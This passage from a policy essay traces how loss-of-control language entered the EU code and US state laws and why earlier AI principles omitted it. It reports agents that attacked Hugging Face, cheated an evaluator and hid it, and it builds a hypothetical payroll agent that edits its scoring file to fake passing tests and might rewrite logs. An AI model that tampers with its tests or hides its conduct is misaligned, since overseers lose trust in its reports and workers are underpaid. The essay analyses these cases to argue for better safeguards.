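Several of these texts nevertheless have common sources. The EU code's are the easiest to trace, because it cites recital 110, which repeats the Bletchley wording. Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first edition, also worked on the code as a vice-chair. The influence seems to have continued after the code, since the definition Bengio's UN panel used in 2026 has the same structure.

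In their findings, California's legislators wrote of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave loss of control as an example. These categories match those in the international report, and they probably reached the legislators through a study that the governor had commissioned. The legislators cited that study, which drew on the report.

The procedures came mostly from companies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the risk framework the code requires to the safety policies developers already had. For example, five months before the code came out, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set capability thresholds and addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others. In their findings, legislators in California and New York described such frameworks as an existing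 industry practice that not every developer followed well enough. The laws make this voluntary practice mandatory, which favours companies that already had a framework.

Some older terms spread along with the new ones. California and New York both define an AI model as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase from the OECD's 2023 definition. TC260 placed its rules on human control in an appendix on "trustworthy AI".

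The new wording is therefore spreading the same way as the older principles, through shared drafters, open borrowing and close copying, but it hasn't reached as many governments. The G20 and UNESCO brought the older principles to governments with no AI industry, which could easily adopt a list of values. Rules for frontier developers matter mainly where those developers work or sell their models. A country with no frontier laboratory and little power over foreign ones has less reason to copy the EU code than Malta had to copy the EU guidelines.

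### The rules and the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the EU delayed most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as scheduled (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The postponed rules include the duty, derived from the 2019 guidelines, to give high-risk systems a stop button, while the newer duties on loss of control are already enforceable.

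The European Parliament presented the changes to the AI Act as help for companies that have to comply (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only gave the EU more time. If she is right, the rules on human oversight could change again before they apply.

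The Commission gained its new powers days after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It can now demand access to frontier models, but the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code leaves most testing to companies. A small unit can read their reports but would struggle to repeat many of the tests. Recent AI incidents were on the 17 September agenda of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate enforcement (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*).

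The attack shows how the definitions differ. The EU code calls for a report within five days of a serious cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. In California, the attack would count as loss of control only if it had caused death or bodily injury. The state's clause on deception might apply instead, because the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI could argue that the cheating happened during an evaluation, and the state could answer that the evaluation was meant to test hacking skills, not to provoke deception. They would still have to settle whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

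The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is close to the remedy that Tucker and colleagues favoured. A court may be able to decide whether the safeguards were adequate without defining loss of control.

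## Why most principles left out loss of control

By 2025 legislators and regulators had defined loss of control and told companies what to do about it. Most earlier principles did neither, although the Asilomar list, the American research plan and Japan's guidelines had already described the problem. The six common explanations for this omission make different predictions about the cases.

| Explanation | What the cases should show |
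| --- | --- |
| Officials and experts thought such AI was remote | Drafters cite timing, and the subject returns when forecasts shorten |
| Consensus removed whatever members disputed | Drafts contain the subject but final texts don't |
| Industry kept it out | Bodies with more company seats are likelier to omit it |
| Drafters began from medical ethics, human rights and privacy law | Drafters who began elsewhere include it, and copies repeat the gap |
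| Researchers formed separate camps, and officials feared ridicule | Inclusion depends on which researchers the drafters knew |
| Present harms deserved the attention | Concern about future risks visibly reduces concern about present ones |

### A distant prospect

Those who left out loss of control often said it was too far in the future. The White House gave this reason in 2016, the European Parliament asked for laws to cover the next 10 to 15 years, and the EU expert group noted that many of its members found AGI unrealistic. Many researchers agreed. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the AI community had reacted badly to warnings about superintelligence because existing systems were so far from it.

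The timing of the change is also consistent with this explanation. Governments began addressing loss of control within months of GPT-4's release, as some prominent researchers were revising their forecasts to earlier dates.

Hagendorff reviewed 21 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and wrote that none discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats, which he called their most striking omission. He suggested that the drafters left these topics out because most of them had a background in computer science. Experts in that field, he wrote, generally considered strong AI "rather absurd", while the people who feared it tended to lack technical experience.

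His observation is wrong as stated. The 21 guidelines include the Asilomar list, which has a principle on superintelligence, and the White House report, which discusses the fear and dismisses it. His explanation also has problems, because many AI researchers had endorsed the Asilomar list. Still, his mistake shows that in 2019 a specialist in AI ethics could read these documents closely and get the impression that nobody had raised the subject.

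Officials who did expect very capable AI might still have seen no point in writing rules for it yet. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe the view that future systems, and the laws around them, could be so different that today's policy work would be useless. They doubt that many researchers held this view firmly.

The belief that AGI was far off plausibly explains why drafters didn't mention it, but not why they also left out ordinary systems with the wrong goals. In a 2016 report, the White House dismissed AGI as a distant concern but treated a cleaning robot that hides the mess as a practical engineering problem. An official who accepted the report's view of AGI's timing could still have written a principle about wrong goals.

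### What consensus can and can't explain

The EU guidelines are the best evidence for the second explanation. The group cut a warning about loss of alignment from its draft after members failed to agree on it.

The need for consensus explains other cases less well. There is no sign that anyone proposed a passage on loss of control for the OECD principles of 2019, so there may have been nothing for consensus to remove. The European Parliament also cut its warning, even though it decides by majority vote. And the need for consensus didn't stop 28 countries with very different governments from naming the problem at Bletchley.

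Wide participation did not generally make the lists shorter, either. Schiff and colleagues found that about half of the public-sector documents came from highly participatory processes, with many contributors or a public consultation. Across their whole collection, documents with less participation tended to cover fewer topics. We would expect the opposite if every added participant could veto topics. However, this is only a correlation, and governments can consult people without needing their consent.

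Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure but disagree about the reasons for it. Their paper recommends such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical question is urgent. For example, someone worried about today's surveillance and someone worried about future superintelligence could both support limits on military AI. Stix was coordinating the EU expert group when she co-wrote the paper, though it uses nothing confidential from that work.

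In 2019, the EU group could have proposed a requirement to test whether a system pursues the goal its designers intended. Members who found AGI unrealistic might still have accepted it, since ordinary software can fail that test. Instead the group called for regular assessments of long-term risk, which gave developers nothing to do. Stix and Maas warn that people who agree only on a broad value give up the chance to argue out their differences and get no usable policy in return.

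The OECD's 2024 override clause is closer to what they recommend. One government could support it because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears a faulty hospital pump. But they acknowledge that people who agree on a rule without discussing the reasons for it may not notice when their agreement stops working. For example, an official who thinks the clause is about faulty pumps has no reason to ask whether an AI system might interfere with its own off switch.

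### Industry's part

Companies and trade associations held half the seats in the EU group, and Thomas Metzinger told a conference that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated", according to Times Higher Education. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on proposed text for the guidelines, which the group didn't adopt. In his 2019 blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with his remarks about ethical whitewashing.

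Their criticism is persuasive about red lines but much less so about long-term risk, where members often did not divide by stakeholder group. Klöver and Fanta mention that Luciano Floridi, one of the two academics who reportedly threatened to leave over the long-term section, had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board. That connects him to Google, but it isn't evidence that Google wanted the section removed.

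The makeup of the drafting bodies also weakens the explanation that business influence kept loss of control out. Business had only four of the 55 seats in the OECD expert group, yet the OECD left the subject out. Executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which wrote that worries about AI learning to disobey were "not unreasonable". In 2023, before governments took up the subject, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction from AI.

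AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, makes nearly the opposite accusation. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that talk of superintelligence suits AI companies because it threatens no current product. If AI stays controllable, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Companies can therefore pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now. If this is right, the companies had little reason to keep loss of control out of the principles.

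The two accusations could each be true of different companies. Many of the firms in the EU group sold or used ordinary software and might have disliked alarming language, whereas the companies that spoke up in 2023 were building the most advanced models. But nobody has produced a record of a company objecting to a passage on loss of control.

Governments may have had their own reasons to leave out loss of control. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies, with their focus on economic growth, sometimes treated ethics as a barrier to innovation. A ministry that wants its citizens to adopt AI also has reason not to frighten them.

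### Where the drafters started

The EU group based its guidelines on fundamental rights partly because its 52 members came from different professions and had little else in common. Smuha describes this choice as an important step towards agreement, and says it also made the guidelines more acceptable outside Europe. The group took its principles from medical ethics, by way of AI4People.

Doctors and human rights lawyers mostly deal with what people and institutions do to other people, and seldom with a tool that works against its user. Doctors do know that a measure can mislead, because a drug can improve a blood test without making patients healthier. But a drug doesn't look for ways to change the test, as an AI system might.

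Drafters who started from other concerns wrote something different, which suggests that starting points mattered. The Pentagon's advisers began with weapons safety, where engineers have always needed ways to stop a system, and they proposed a clause on stopping AI. The Japanese and American drafters who read research on AI safety wrote about systems that meet their targets in unintended ways.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention leaves out loss of control, although governments had already discussed it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its negotiators worked from human rights law.

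Still, the older frameworks had room for loss of control, though they didn't prompt anyone to think of it. AI4People put Asilomar's caution about future capabilities under "do no harm", and the EU draft's principle of autonomy included freedom from subordination to AI. Japan's ministry suggested the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as a model but also proposed a principle of controllability.

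The omission then spread through copying. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and Malta took most of its own from the EU group, so these four texts reflect at most two independent decisions to omit loss of control. The OECD may not have made a decision at all, if nobody raised the subject. Malta's drafters, however, had seen the subject in the Asilomar list, which they considered, and still kept to the European model.

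### Two camps of researchers

In January 2019, while the EU group was revising its draft, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described two seemingly separate communities of researchers, one studying immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms and the other studying less certain risks such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh considered it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations developed now could change what happens later, and researchers working on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

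*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by looking at who co-wrote 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps.

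Those figures may exaggerate the distance. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both lists. The papers were also published after the main principles, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who advised governments in 2018 and 2019.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the content of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 papers on AI safety. Self-improving AI appeared almost only in the safety papers, and the right to challenge an automated decision almost only in the ethics papers. Both groups of papers covered opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The safety papers have gradually become more like the ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may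 only reflect AI writing tools making all papers sound alike.

The Japanese, American and Californian texts on control all drew on work by safety researchers, which supports the idea that contact between researchers and drafters mattered. But Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn sat on the EU group alongside critics of the long-term section. The two sides argued and failed to agree, so a lack of contact alone can't explain why the group cut the section.

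Fear of ridicule is harder to document. Smuha describes AI ethics as once having been a field for "sci-fi loving philosophers", which suggests that people in the field were glad to lose that reputation. Even Avin and Belfield, who worked at a centre for the study of existential risk, advised the EU group to avoid the "robot apocalypse" story. The embarrassment had evidently faded by September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions the speech in its review of the assumptions behind such claims.

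But no official admits in the drafting records that embarrassment was the reason. And in the documents that Schiff and colleagues scored, cultural sensitivity and psychological harm, which don't sound like science fiction, were among the least covered topics, along with AGI.

The division of researchers into camps may best explain why most principles neglected wrong goals in ordinary systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the usual labels describe researchers' differences poorly. They suggest asking separately how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The city office's complaints program uses existing technology, and its harm is immediate, certain and modest, so by those measures it belongs with present harms. But most of the researchers who had studied its fault were in the safety camp. A drafter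 who consulted an ethics researcher would have heard about bias, and one who avoided safety researchers because they talked about superintelligence would have missed their work on badly chosen targets.

Public quarrels can also make officials stop listening to either side. Stix and Maas cite nanotechnology, where a 2003 dispute between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced a complicated field to a caricature. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War. Those scientists agreed on concrete aims, kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

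### The case for leaving it out

Some people think the drafters were right to leave out loss of control. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", as Baum reported in 2016. In Roytburg and Miller's summary of the argument, money, talent and attention are limited, so effort spent on unlikely catastrophes can't go towards reducing harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until the unlikely danger has been dealt with.

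Loi and colleagues criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of preventing an extinction that would keep a trillion future people from being born. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 1 trillion, or 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. By that arithmetic, almost no present injustice can take priority, because one can always imagine a future large enough to outweigh it. The 1% is also a guess based on expert opinion, since nobody can observe how often AGI causes extinction.

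They also argue that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible as misaligned AI, but longtermists give it far less attention. They add that treating AGI as inevitable turns the political choice of whether to build it, and on what terms, into a technical problem.

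These are good reasons not to organise AI policy around a calculation about trillions of unborn people, but weaker reasons to leave loss of control out of a list of principles. Protecting the lives and property of people alive today is reason enough to want an AI system that stops when told to. Uncertainty doesn't justify the omission either, since an official who ignores a risk is also guessing at its probability. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and write that highly capable models already need urgent governance. They object to making AGI the sole focus, which none of the principle documents did.

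Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied in a 2023 letter to *Nature* titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about doomsday make people care less about present problems such as bias. The study involved three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Participants who had seen dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

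The experiments address only part of the distraction argument, because they measured what members of the public worried about, not how ministries allocate money or how drafters use their time. The EU group's history supports the critics on drafters' time. The group was short of it, and no subject took up more discussion than long-term risk. But that time went to arguing about whether AGI is possible, and a requirement about wrong goals in existing systems would not have depended on the answer.

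There is limited evidence that this explanation describes what drafters did. AI4People did warn that misplaced fears could hold back useful AI. But the OECD and the G20 published no comparison of present and future harms, so there is no evidence that they considered the trade-off and made a choice.

### Did robustness and oversight clauses cover it?

Another defence is that the principles left out very little. Of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's table, 15 cover safety or cybersecurity and 12 cover human oversight, control or auditing. A company that tested its systems thoroughly, supervised them well and kept records would catch many wrong goals without using the term.

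Suppose a company gives an AI agent its payroll software, which passes 80 of 100 automated tests, and tells it to raise the score. The agent fixes eight faults, which brings the score to 88. Then it edits the scoring file so that the other twelve tests always count as passed. The company sees a score of 100 and installs software that still has twelve faults, one of which underpays night workers.

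This is reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The company wanted working software but asked for a high score, and the agent found an easier way to get that score than making the software work. Several clauses from 2019 apply to this case.

| Clause | How it applies | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: accuracy, reliability and reproducibility | The reported score is false | A second run gives the same false score |
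| EU: resilience to attack and security | Something altered a file that needed protection | The agent had permission to edit the file, and nobody attacked |
| EU: human oversight | A supervisor can step in | The supervisor sees a perfect score |
| EU and OECD: traceability | A log can show the edit | Someone has to read it and see why the edit matters |
| OECD: safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse | The company was using the agent normally | Testers get no hint to look for tampering |
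| EU and OECD: accountability | The company answers for the unpaid wages | This usually happens after the harm |
| Defense Innovation Board: detect and avoid unintended consequences | The tampering was unintended | The clause gives no method for detecting it |

The defence is therefore partly right. The clauses on traceability and auditing would give the company the evidence it needs, and those on accountability would require somebody to pay the night workers. But each safeguard depends on a person suspecting that the score might be false, and the drafters gave that person no reason to suspect it because they assumed that a system's failure would be obvious.

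The missing instruction is to check whether the system can change the measure by which people judge it. The company could then keep the scoring file where the agent can't edit it and hold back 50 similar tests that the agent never sees. If the software passed 44 of those tests, the gap between that 88% and the reported 100% would reveal the problem before anyone's wages were wrong.

Ethics and safety researchers could both have supported such a rule without giving up their priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups study misleading benchmarks, ethics researchers because they care about fair outcomes and safety researchers because they want to know what a system can do. The rule also did not have to wait for better technology, since Japan had already told developers to test for reward hacking in its 2017 guidelines.

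The clauses work less well when the agent is more capable. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator in 2026 and tried to hide it. If the payroll agent could also rewrite the log, the company would lose its record of the edit, and with it the most useful of the 2019 safeguards.
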